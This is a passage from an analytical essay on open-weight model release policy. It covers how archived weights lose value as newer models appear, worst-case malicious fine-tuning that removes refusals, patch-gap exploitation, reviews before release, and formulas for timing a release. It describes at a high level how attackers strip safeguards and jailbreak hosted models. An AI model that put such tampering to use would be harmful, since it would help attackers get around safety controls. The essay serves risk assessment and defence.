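or nothing if *s* is larger. The substitute might be a newer open model, a hosted model that the attacker can jailbreak, or a textbook. For a diplomatic cable *s* is usually zero, so the recording keeps its full value for as long as the secret matters. For a model, *s* rises whenever somebody releases a better one that is just as weakly protected. The archived model's own *c* rises only when people learn to get more out of the same weights.

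### How quickly newer models take over

Most new open models don't outperform the best existing open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, lists only 23 that beat every open model before them.

Newer open models soon overtake even the best one. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 at 142.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B passed it after 58 days with 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowly passed Qwen after another 129 days, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 passed V3.2 after another 57. Some of these gains are smaller than the margin of error, but the upward trend is clear. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6, more than nine points above R1's score eleven months earlier.

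Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. An attacker without a rack of servers may therefore do better with a recent small model than with an old large one.

Open models also follow closely behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

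Other measurements found a larger gap. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to train on. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the lag had changed little by October.

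The gap between open and closed models is a poor guide to how fast archived weights lose value. Someone who has kept Kimi K3 will compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they can also download and alter, rather than with a closed model protected by working filters and account bans. The gap matters more to defenders, who can use the closed model first.

### If open releases continue

If the best open score keeps rising by ten points a year, the best substitute for an archived copy of Kimi K2.6 will score about 162 by April 2027 and 182 by April 2029. If developers still rely on refusal training, an attacker will be able to strip the new model's safeguards as easily as K2.6's, and will have gained nothing by keeping K2.6 for three years.

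Later methods of improving old weights would change this only if they helped the old model more than the new one. To match the newest model in 2029, K2.6 would have to gain 30 points more than that model did from the same methods. As long as open releases continue this way, the objection holds, and old weights are very different from stored ciphertext.

### If open releases stop

Now suppose that open releases end in December 2028, when the best open model would score about 178 on the same trend. The copy of K2.6 is still worthless, since attackers can get the 2028 model instead. The last models released keep their value because no newer open model overtakes them. They remain the best option until an attacker can afford to train a replacement or gets past the safeguards on a hosted model.

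How much the final release adds depends on what an attacker would use without it. If the previous model scored 175 and is still available, the final one adds only three points. Its developer could fairly claim that publishing it changed little, but the previous model's developer could have said the same about its own release. Together, the open models add the difference between 178 and the score an attacker could reach without any open weights, which might be far below 175.

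A halt to publishing model weights would have to be nearly universal, because one capable developer who continued could keep supplying substitutes. No such halt had happened by December 2026. Z.AI at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in publishing the weights to cybersecurity risk. But Z.AI published the weights three weeks after the Axios report. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of closed models did not cover open ones.

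Releases could also end without a ban. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Developers that can't earn enough from models they give away may stop publishing the best ones.

### If newer models never learn the subject

Developers might instead keep publishing models but filter hazardous material out of the training data. New models would then improve at almost everything while doing worse than old ones on the filtered subject, so *V* has to be calculated by comparing scores on that subject alone.

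Rosati and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the difference. After fine-tuning on the missing biology, the unfiltered model led the filtered one by about 15 points. The lead fell to 6 points once the team had rewritten the filtered model's weights. Better tampering can therefore make an archived unfiltered model less valuable by improving the filtered substitute.

Those two models were the same size and age. A filtered model from 2029 would probably reason much better than an unfiltered one from 2026 and make better use of any scientific paper it received, which would narrow the gap further. The old model might still be worth keeping for facts the new one lacks. But this assumes that every capable open developer filters. If one doesn't, an attacker could use its newest model instead of the old one, and the newest is probably better at the hazardous subject too.

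### Hazards that age at different speeds

A model's ability is less dangerous if its targets have changed since the model was released. Software changes quickly. Once a company fixes a flaw, the ability to exploit it is useless against everyone who has installed the fix. Defenders can also run newer models on their own code to find the flaws an old model would find.

In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, that April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been public for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical software flaws called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous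 about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for the costly changes ahead. He also notes that developers are fixing the flaws, which is making some of the old models' skills obsolete.

A published security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so attackers can exploit the delay before the fix reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but not yet in the version people were using. The model turned these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

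Some software may stay vulnerable for much longer. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that programs never perfectly specify what people want from them, which leaves room for errors. Modern programs also depend on systems run by other organisations that don't share their code, so nobody can check the whole. An old model's hacking skills may therefore lose their value faster against a browser that updates itself than against a hospital's ageing equipment.

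Biological hazards decline even more slowly. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, predicts that by 2035 jailbreaking Claude Fable 5.2 will be trivial, while anything biological it can help with will be as deadly as it is today. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight the way they can update software. The hazard from the same knowledge could still fall, though, because governments can stockpile vaccines and treatments, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders.

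Much stronger AI might also help defenders. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects that if someone releases a dangerous open model in 2028, superintelligent AI will probably catch any terrorists who use it to build a weapon. He thinks such systems could limit the damage even from mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The essay objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which governments are unlikely to agree on in time, and that early forms of the biological risk already exist while the superintelligent defenders don't. That objection is strong for the next few years but weaker for saved weights that somebody attacks in 2035, because defenders will have had much longer to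 prepare by then.

Even if an old model's biological knowledge is still dangerous in 2035, an attacker will use a newer, weakly protected model if one has the same knowledge. The closest match to stored ciphertext is an old model with biological knowledge that no later open model has, either because developers stopped releasing weights or because they all filtered their data.

### Getting more out of old weights

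A test at release gives only a minimum for *c*, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same weights. One response is to judge an open release by its training compute, or by how accurately the model predicts text, rather than by what people can get it to do when it is released.

For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an ordinary chat model in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 questions with long worked-out answers. A cheap round of fine-tuning on these examples could make Llama reason at length before it answers, which was not possible when Meta released it. If DeepSeek had kept its R1 model closed, Llama would have become the most capable open reasoning model more than six months after any pre-release assessment.

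The s1 team measured the gain on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Before training, it solved 8 of the 30 problems in a difficult school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 17, helped by a technique that made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips.

A developer can also gain a lot from further training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI announced it only three months after publishing K3's weights. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (字母榜, 2026) reports that it scored 1,846 on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on real work tasks, 312 points above K3. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 312-point lead means winning about 86% of comparisons. On questions that Moonshot AI designed to provoke errors, the share of false statements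 fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Few attackers have Moonshot AI's staff or training systems, but anyone can download K3, the model it started from.

These gains did little to make the old files attractive, because a better substitute was available each time. DeepSeek published R1, which was much cheaper to run than Llama, so an attacker had little reason to convert the older model. The s1 paper took the reasoning in its examples from a newer Google model. Moonshot AI published the improved Kimi, so attackers could simply download it. If open releases stopped, however, people could still train old models on answers from newer hosted ones, and would have no newer open model to switch to.

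Training computation is also a crude guide to what an old model might become. According to estimates in Edwards and Emberson's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 took only 5% more computation to train than the May 2025 version of R1, yet it scores 4.3 points higher. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about five times as much as R1 and scores 16 points lower. If OpenAI published GPT-4's weights now, this would count as a more serious release than R1 under a rule based only on computation. That would be right only if later methods could lift GPT-4 past R1, and nobody has shown that they can. The possibility of later gains is a good reason to treat tests at release as provisional, but it isn't enough to predict how much a particular model will gain.

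### Would a ban come in time?

Mcmurchie and the blogger Scott Alexander disagree about how much this matters. Mcmurchie argues that future safety improvements may be unable to undo the spread of dangerous capabilities that developers have already released, and that the chance of a small group doing something terrible keeps growing. He says his examples, which include bioweapons and an attack on air traffic control, are guesses.

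In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander is neutral about open weights. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. He also expects criminals to cause billions in losses by hacking with open models, and governments to then panic and ban open weights. He argues that fighting for a ban before then would use up political support and still fail.

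Bioterrorism worries Alexander more. But the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so governments would react to an early attack that killed a few people. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no early attack to react to.

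A rough calculation shows how much depends on the frequency of attacks. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If each takes 4.3 months, the doubling time that the essay on hoarded jailbreaks assumed for AI capability, the whole interval lasts about 3.2 years. If attacks happen at random, at an average of *r* a year, the chance of none in that time is

*e*^(−3.2*r*),

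or 4% at one attack a year and 53% at one every five years. Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would improve the odds of a warning. But investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped, and a model running offline leaves no record with any company.

The ban that Alexander expects would stop new releases but leave existing copies in circulation. The last open models released before the ban would stay worth attacking, and Mcmurchie's point about capabilities that nobody can take back would fully apply to them. His point is much less persuasive while open releases continue, because attackers have better models available. Mcmurchie adds that the dangerous model might be an open equivalent of Fable 5.2 that appears next year, so he is partly concerned about new releases.

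Whether it is safe to wait for a first small disaster before imposing a ban therefore depends on how much more people could get out of the models already in circulation. If those models could never do much more than double the deadliness of an attack, the ban would still prevent the worst outcomes. But if further training could later make them fifty times as useful to an attacker, the ban would have come too late, even though no earlier test had found a model that dangerous.

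## How release reviews allow for attacks that do not yet exist

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to publish based only on the attacks it knows about. In the most thorough reviews, reviewers assume that attackers will remove every safeguard, so a new way of removing one wouldn't change their conclusions. But testers can measure only what current methods get out of a model, and later methods may get more.

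### Fine-tuning a model to do harm

Reviews of open models have often reported how frequently the model refuses harmful requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but attackers can change it. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

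They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could collect specialist data but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. When they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities.

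For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. They compared the altered model with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the other three internal tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

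For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

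### What the worst case settles

If the altered model is safe enough to publish, it doesn't matter how long the refusals last. Anyone who later finds a quicker way to remove them would end up with roughly the model that OpenAI had already tested. This is an advantage over a review that relies on safeguards, because nobody can confidently estimate how long a safeguard will last.

Testing with a large budget also allows for some of the future fall in computing costs. Suppose the worst-case training costs $1 million, the bottom of OpenAI's assumed range, and an attacker has $10,000. The price has to fall a hundredfold before that attacker can repeat it. If only hardware improves, at the illustrative rate of 1.4 times a year, this takes

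ln(100) / ln(1.4) ≈ 14 years.

An elevenfold improvement in the attack would cut the wait to less than seven years. The calculation also doesn't rule out an attack by someone who already has $1 million, since that attacker can use better methods as soon as they appear.

The test can't show the upper limit of what the model might do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that its scores could have been raised by larger training sets, better software around the model, or further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They didn't try this last attack, but they had some indirect evidence that it would bring no quick gains, because an OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology text did no better than gpt-oss.

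The hacking results may become outdated sooner than the biology results. OpenAI tested with simpler software than earlier studies, which had improved models' hacking by having software track progress and divide the work among several copies of the model. Such software could compensate for poor time management without any change to the weights.

A dangerous result would have been a strong reason not to publish, but a reassuring one covers only the methods that OpenAI tried. The machine learning professor David Krueger similarly told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

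### Bringing in outsiders

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Among other changes, OpenAI corrected a laboratory-protocol test that had overestimated models' performance, and it added training data closer to that test.

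METR remained concerned that OpenAI had not published the criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the model would have to improve to become too dangerous to publish. The necessary improvement may have been small, since METR notes that o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and the altered gpt-oss was not far behind o3.

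OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its version. An old model could plausibly become more dangerous this way years after release, without the start-up intending any harm.

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no leading open model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. They also wrote that testers have concentrated on fine-tuning and neglected other kinds of tampering, such as merging models or deleting weights. No review covers all the known methods, so reviews can miss existing attacks as well as future ones.

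### Comparing a model with those already public

OpenAI's researchers also estimated the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss, meaning the harm it would enable beyond what other models already made possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus by January 2025 that reviewers should judge openness by its marginal risk.

The altered gpt-oss was generally better at biology than DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, the leading open models of the time. But on most of the tests, at least one of those models already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was possible. They hadn't fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss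 added.

A comparison with open models stays fairly reliable over time, because nobody can withdraw them. DeepSeek R1 will still be available to anyone who might otherwise use gpt-oss. A hosted model is a less reliable baseline, since its developer can retire it or strengthen its filters. This can happen suddenly, as it did when Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June 2026. Even between two open models, equal scores at release don't guarantee equal scores later, because a new training method might improve one much more than the other.

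Assessing only marginal risk can also miss an increase that builds up over many releases. If each new model adds two points to the best open score, and each developer compares its model only with the last one, ten releases will add 20 points without any single step looking large. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. That requires a developer to name a level of ability at which it would refuse to publish, however many similar models were already available.

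### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, relied heavily on marginal risk when it released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and works with text, images and audio. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported at the time that the company was keeping back a smaller model's weights for testing. The company released that model on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

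Thinking Machines published its release policy on 31 July, after both sets of weights were out. To decide whether to release a model, the company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. It also asks whether defenders are ready, for example whether organisations can fix their software early or catch attacks in progress.

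Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company would therefore open a model in stages. It might begin with monitored access over the internet or with vetted defenders, or let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

It tested the two Inkling models in three ways:

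- Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether they could put it to use. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its users' work.
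- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use.

The conclusion is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open model on the day of its release. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives it 63.8% on a test of computer tasks, compared with 82.7% for the open model GLM 5.2. The card is much less informative about danger. It reports that the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed, but gives no scores for them. The published safety scores are for refusing harmful requests, so they are little help in judging weights that anyone can alter. The company advises users to add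 outside filters rather than rely on refusals alone.

The comparison used the open models and test methods of July 2026. Its results may be especially likely to become outdated for Inkling, because Thinking Machines designed the model for customers to train further. The policy does allow for improving defences, which may make a model that the company holds back today safe to release later. Once the company has released a model, however, new evidence can only improve its next release decision.

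### What advisers recommend

The UK AI Security Institute considers worst-case fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. It also wants auditors to have full access to the weights, because they can't assess tampering by sending questions to a hosted model. In its August 2025 advice, the institute acknowledges that no current method offers a hard guarantee, but it doesn't specify how long a release should remain safe, how much room to leave for better attacks, or when to test a released model again.

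In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. They argue that an ability acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one, because a developer can't choose who gets the weights or monitor what those people do with them. They would therefore set the danger threshold lower for open models and judge each model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. The threshold could rise as society becomes better at withstanding attacks. They give no figure for the margin, so two developers following this advice could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

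Under their framework, a developer should also test again after a material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's design, the tools it can use or the form of release. These are all changes the developer makes, so a new attack published by somebody else doesn't trigger another test, although it could change the risk of a released model just as much. If a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues say that the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. They also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative effect of many releases has changed the threshold for the next one.

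Zhang comes closer to asking for a date. He finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The description would cover six attributes, including technical skill, money and time horizon. For released weights, a reviewer could use the time horizon to state whether the attacker acts in the first month or returns after five years with newer methods. The two cases call for different tests, and a reviewer who doesn't choose between them will in practice test only for the first.

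All of this advice is voluntary. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. One company could release a model after little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

### How cryptographers prepare for unknown attacks

Cryptographers also can't test against attacks that nobody has invented. They take several precautions to compensate, and what happened to an encryption method called SIKE shows how much each one helps.

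SIKE let two computers agree on a key that was meant to stay secret even from someone with a quantum computer. Each side kept secret a route from one elliptic curve (a kind of equation long used in cryptography) to another. For their keys to match, each side also had to publish where its route sent certain points on the starting curve. The underlying design dated from 2011. SIKE's designers entered it in NIST's competition to choose post-quantum encryption in 2017.

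On 5 July 2022, after three rounds of public review, NIST chose its first winners and kept SIKE among four candidates for further study. On 30 July, two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published an attack that used a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to recover the secret route from those extra points. Their program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, without a quantum computer.

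After years of public attempts to break SIKE, Castryck and Decru succeeded before NIST could adopt it. The design had looked secure for 11 years, but this was a weak guarantee, because the theorem needed to break it had been available the whole time. If Castryck and Decru had found the attack a few years later, governments might already have been using SIKE.

Extra key length did not protect SIKE. An attack broke its largest version, meant for the highest of NIST's security levels, in less than 21 hours.

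Combining two encryption methods can protect data even if one is later broken. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, always combined with an established elliptic-curve method. An eavesdropper who recorded those sessions and later used the 2022 attack on SIKE would still have to break the elliptic-curve method, which would take a large quantum computer.

The damage was small because NIST had planned for algorithms to be replaced. It had already selected the lattice method that became ML-KEM, so its programme didn't depend on SIKE. In 2025 it also chose HQC, which relies on a different mathematical problem, as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM.

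### Which precautions would work for weights

Cryptographers can publish an encryption method for anyone to attack before it is adopted, because its security depends on a secret key. A model's safeguard has no such key, and publishing the protected weights for a trial would be the same as releasing them. A developer could instead apply the safeguard to a model too weak to be dangerous, publish that model, and offer prizes for defeating the safeguard. This would be clearly better than relying on the designers' own tests, which have repeatedly missed simple attacks.

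Success on a weak model wouldn't prove that the safeguard works on a strong one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. The developer could let vetted outsiders attack the strong model privately, but they would be few and would probably have weeks, whereas SIKE's reviewers had years. Holding back each model for a five-year trial is hardly realistic when the best open model can be overtaken within two months. A safeguard method could still go through a long trial, because developers can reuse it on later models.

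**A margin.** Developers have no way to lengthen a safeguard as cryptographers lengthen a key, but they can leave room below the level of ability they consider dangerous. Let *k* be the highest score that testers can get from the altered model, *m* an allowance for later methods, and *d* the score at which the developer would refuse to publish. The developer releases the weights only if

*k* + *m* < *d*.

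OpenAI's gpt-oss study estimated *k*. Its researchers didn't publish *d*, and they set no value for *m*.

A developer could estimate *m* by applying current methods to older open models and measuring how much their scores have risen since release. For instance, the s1 fine-tuning added 9 correct answers to Qwen2.5-32B's score in a mathematics competition, so a test before that training would have needed an allowance of at least 9. Past gains can't rule out a larger jump, as the break of SIKE showed, but an estimate with a known basis is better than silently leaving *m* at zero.

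Adding a margin is also a much greater sacrifice for a developer than using a longer key is for a cryptographer, because a larger *m* means withholding models that may be harmless and that many people would find useful. Competing developers will want to keep *m* small, which is a good reason for somebody else to set it, or at least for developers to publish it before they see the results.

Combining safeguards is easy, but it protects less than combining two unrelated kinds of encryption, because fine-tuning can undo both refusal training and unlearning. Filtering the training data adds a different kind of obstacle, though O'Brien and colleagues found no combination of safeguards that withstood an attack using both fine-tuning and documents supplied to the model.

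Planned replacement can't protect weights that are already public, just as new encryption can't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

Re-testing a released model could still help people defend against it. A developer could commit to repeating its worst-case tests every year and whenever someone publishes a substantially better way to tamper with or improve a model. If the results got worse, software companies could look for the flaws the old model had learned to exploit, and companies that make DNA to order could tighten their screening. The developer would also have a better estimate of *m* for its next release.

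## When to release if safeguards may fail later

A developer that can't make a safeguard last can still choose when to release the weights. Delaying release reduces the harm if, by the time the safeguard fails, defences are in place or attackers could get the same capability elsewhere. Mosca's inequality, the planning rule for stored ciphertext, could help calculate how much a delay would reduce the harm.

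### How long a release leaves people exposed

The adaptation that follows is original and comes from no published source. It uses four periods, in years:

- *w* is the time from today until the developer releases the weights.
- *z* is the safeguard lifetime, from the release until attackers can undo the safeguard.
- *s* is the time from today until an equally capable substitute exists without protection.
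- *d* is the time from today until defences make the capability harmless.

Attackers can use the capability from year *w* + *z*. The release stops adding to the danger when a substitute appears or the defences are ready, whichever comes sooner. The exposed period is therefore

max(0, min(*s*, *d*) − (*w* + *z*)).

Suppose a substitute will appear in 2 years, defences will take 5 years and the safeguard will last six months. If the developer releases the weights today, the exposed period is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 years. A one-year delay shortens it to 0.5 years, and an 18-month delay reduces it to zero. The substitute would still give attackers the capability from year 2 until the defences were ready in year 5.

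If refusal training is the only safeguard, *z* is practically zero. The exposed period is then 2 years for an immediate release and 1 year for a release delayed by one year.

A developer rarely knows *z*, and planning with its average can understate the expected exposure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers undo the safeguard at once and a 20% chance that it lasts 2.5 years. The average is still six months, but the expected exposure is higher than if the safeguard were certain to last six months, because any time it lasts after the danger has passed doesn't reduce exposure.

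| Safeguard lifetime | Exposed years if released now | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain, averaging 6 months | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| None (refusal training alone) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Counting the safeguard's lifetime, *z*, from release makes sense if attackers need the weights to develop an attack. But many attacks are general methods that researchers keep improving whether or not a particular model is out. If someone publishes a method that defeats this safeguard six months from now, a model released in a year will have no working safeguard from the start. Its exposed period is then 1 year instead of 0.5, though the developer would at least learn of the attack before releasing the model. For attacks like that, *z* should run from today, and the larger of *w* and *z* replaces their sum.

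The formula also treats *d* as a single date, although defences usually improve by degrees. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent, and that reduction can be partial. A model may also be harmless at release but become dangerous later. Toner warns in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case *z* is the time until attackers can bring out the capability, even if the model never had a safeguard to remove.

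### Whom withholding delays

A delay also keeps the model from defenders, who may have more trouble finding a substitute than attackers do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies with this in mind:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or limits who can use it.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get early access, and the weights come out later with default safeguards.
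- **Safeguarded release:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted release:** the developer publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

While the developer withholds the model, attackers and defenders both look for a substitute. They might train one, steal one, imitate a hosted model's answers or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers succeed at a constant rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

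To find out whom withholding favours, Commey adds up the years in which each side can expect to have the capability, giving later years less weight. For a side with rate *λ*, and a discount rate *ρ*, the total is

*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

At Commey's *ρ* of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 weighted years and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months. Withholding favours attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do, because *A* always rises with *λ*.

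Without a release, a side finds a substitute within one year with probability 1 − *e*^(−*λ*). Releasing the weights immediately therefore adds *e*^(−*λ*) to its chance of having the capability at the end of that year. This increase is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders.

These results don't by themselves justify release, because they compare access rather than harm. They also leave out opportunistic attackers, such as ordinary criminals who would never find a substitute on their own. A release raises their chance of having the capability from almost 0 to 1. The capability might also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

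All else equal, faster substitution by attackers always strengthens the case for release. Release may be better than controlled access above some rate of substitution. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or the permanent losses are large enough, controlled access is better at every rate.

When Commey combined all these effects using the illustrative values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate safeguarded release. Controlled access came third and minimally restricted release last. The search covered windows of up to two years. Commey warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

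The ranking also changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of values, safeguarded release was best in 43.6%, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3% and safeguarded release fell to 33.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and aren't the probability that each policy is right. The model is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure than for choosing a policy.

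### Safeguards that fail later

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards immediately. In the model, safeguards help only by deterring opportunistic attackers, and at baseline they prevent 62% of those attackers' misuse. This deterrence lasts forever in the model, which is hard to believe when anyone can download a copy with the safeguards removed.

No version of the model includes a safeguard that works for a while and then fails. The closest is an extension that adds a lag between the release of the weights and the time when attackers or defenders can use them effectively. Such lags are realistic, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. But Commey gives both kinds of open release the same lag, so the lag can't represent time gained by a safeguard.

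It is fairly easy to add one for sophisticated attackers. Suppose they find substitutes at rate *λ* and can undo the safeguard in year *w* + *z*. If defences are still far off, the extra time with the capability that they can expect to gain from the release is

*e*^(−*λ*(*w* + *z*)) / *λ*.

At Commey's rate of 0.95, an immediate release with no effective safeguard gives experts 1.05 extra years. A safeguard that lasts six months reduces this to 0.65 years, and adding a one-year delay reduces it to 0.25. A temporary safeguard therefore has some value against experts, which Commey's model does not capture. Here, a month of delay reduces the extra time as much as a month of safeguard lifetime, but the developer can be sure only of the delay.

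### A head start for defenders

In a defender-first window, the developer lets selected defenders use the model before it publishes the weights. Commey counts the window as a success only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If *T*_P is the time the defenders take, *T*_S the time the attackers take and *τ* the length of the window, the condition is

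*T*_P < min(*T*_S, *τ*).

If defenders complete their work at rate *μ* and attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, the probability of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers, and the bracket is the chance that one of them finishes within the window.

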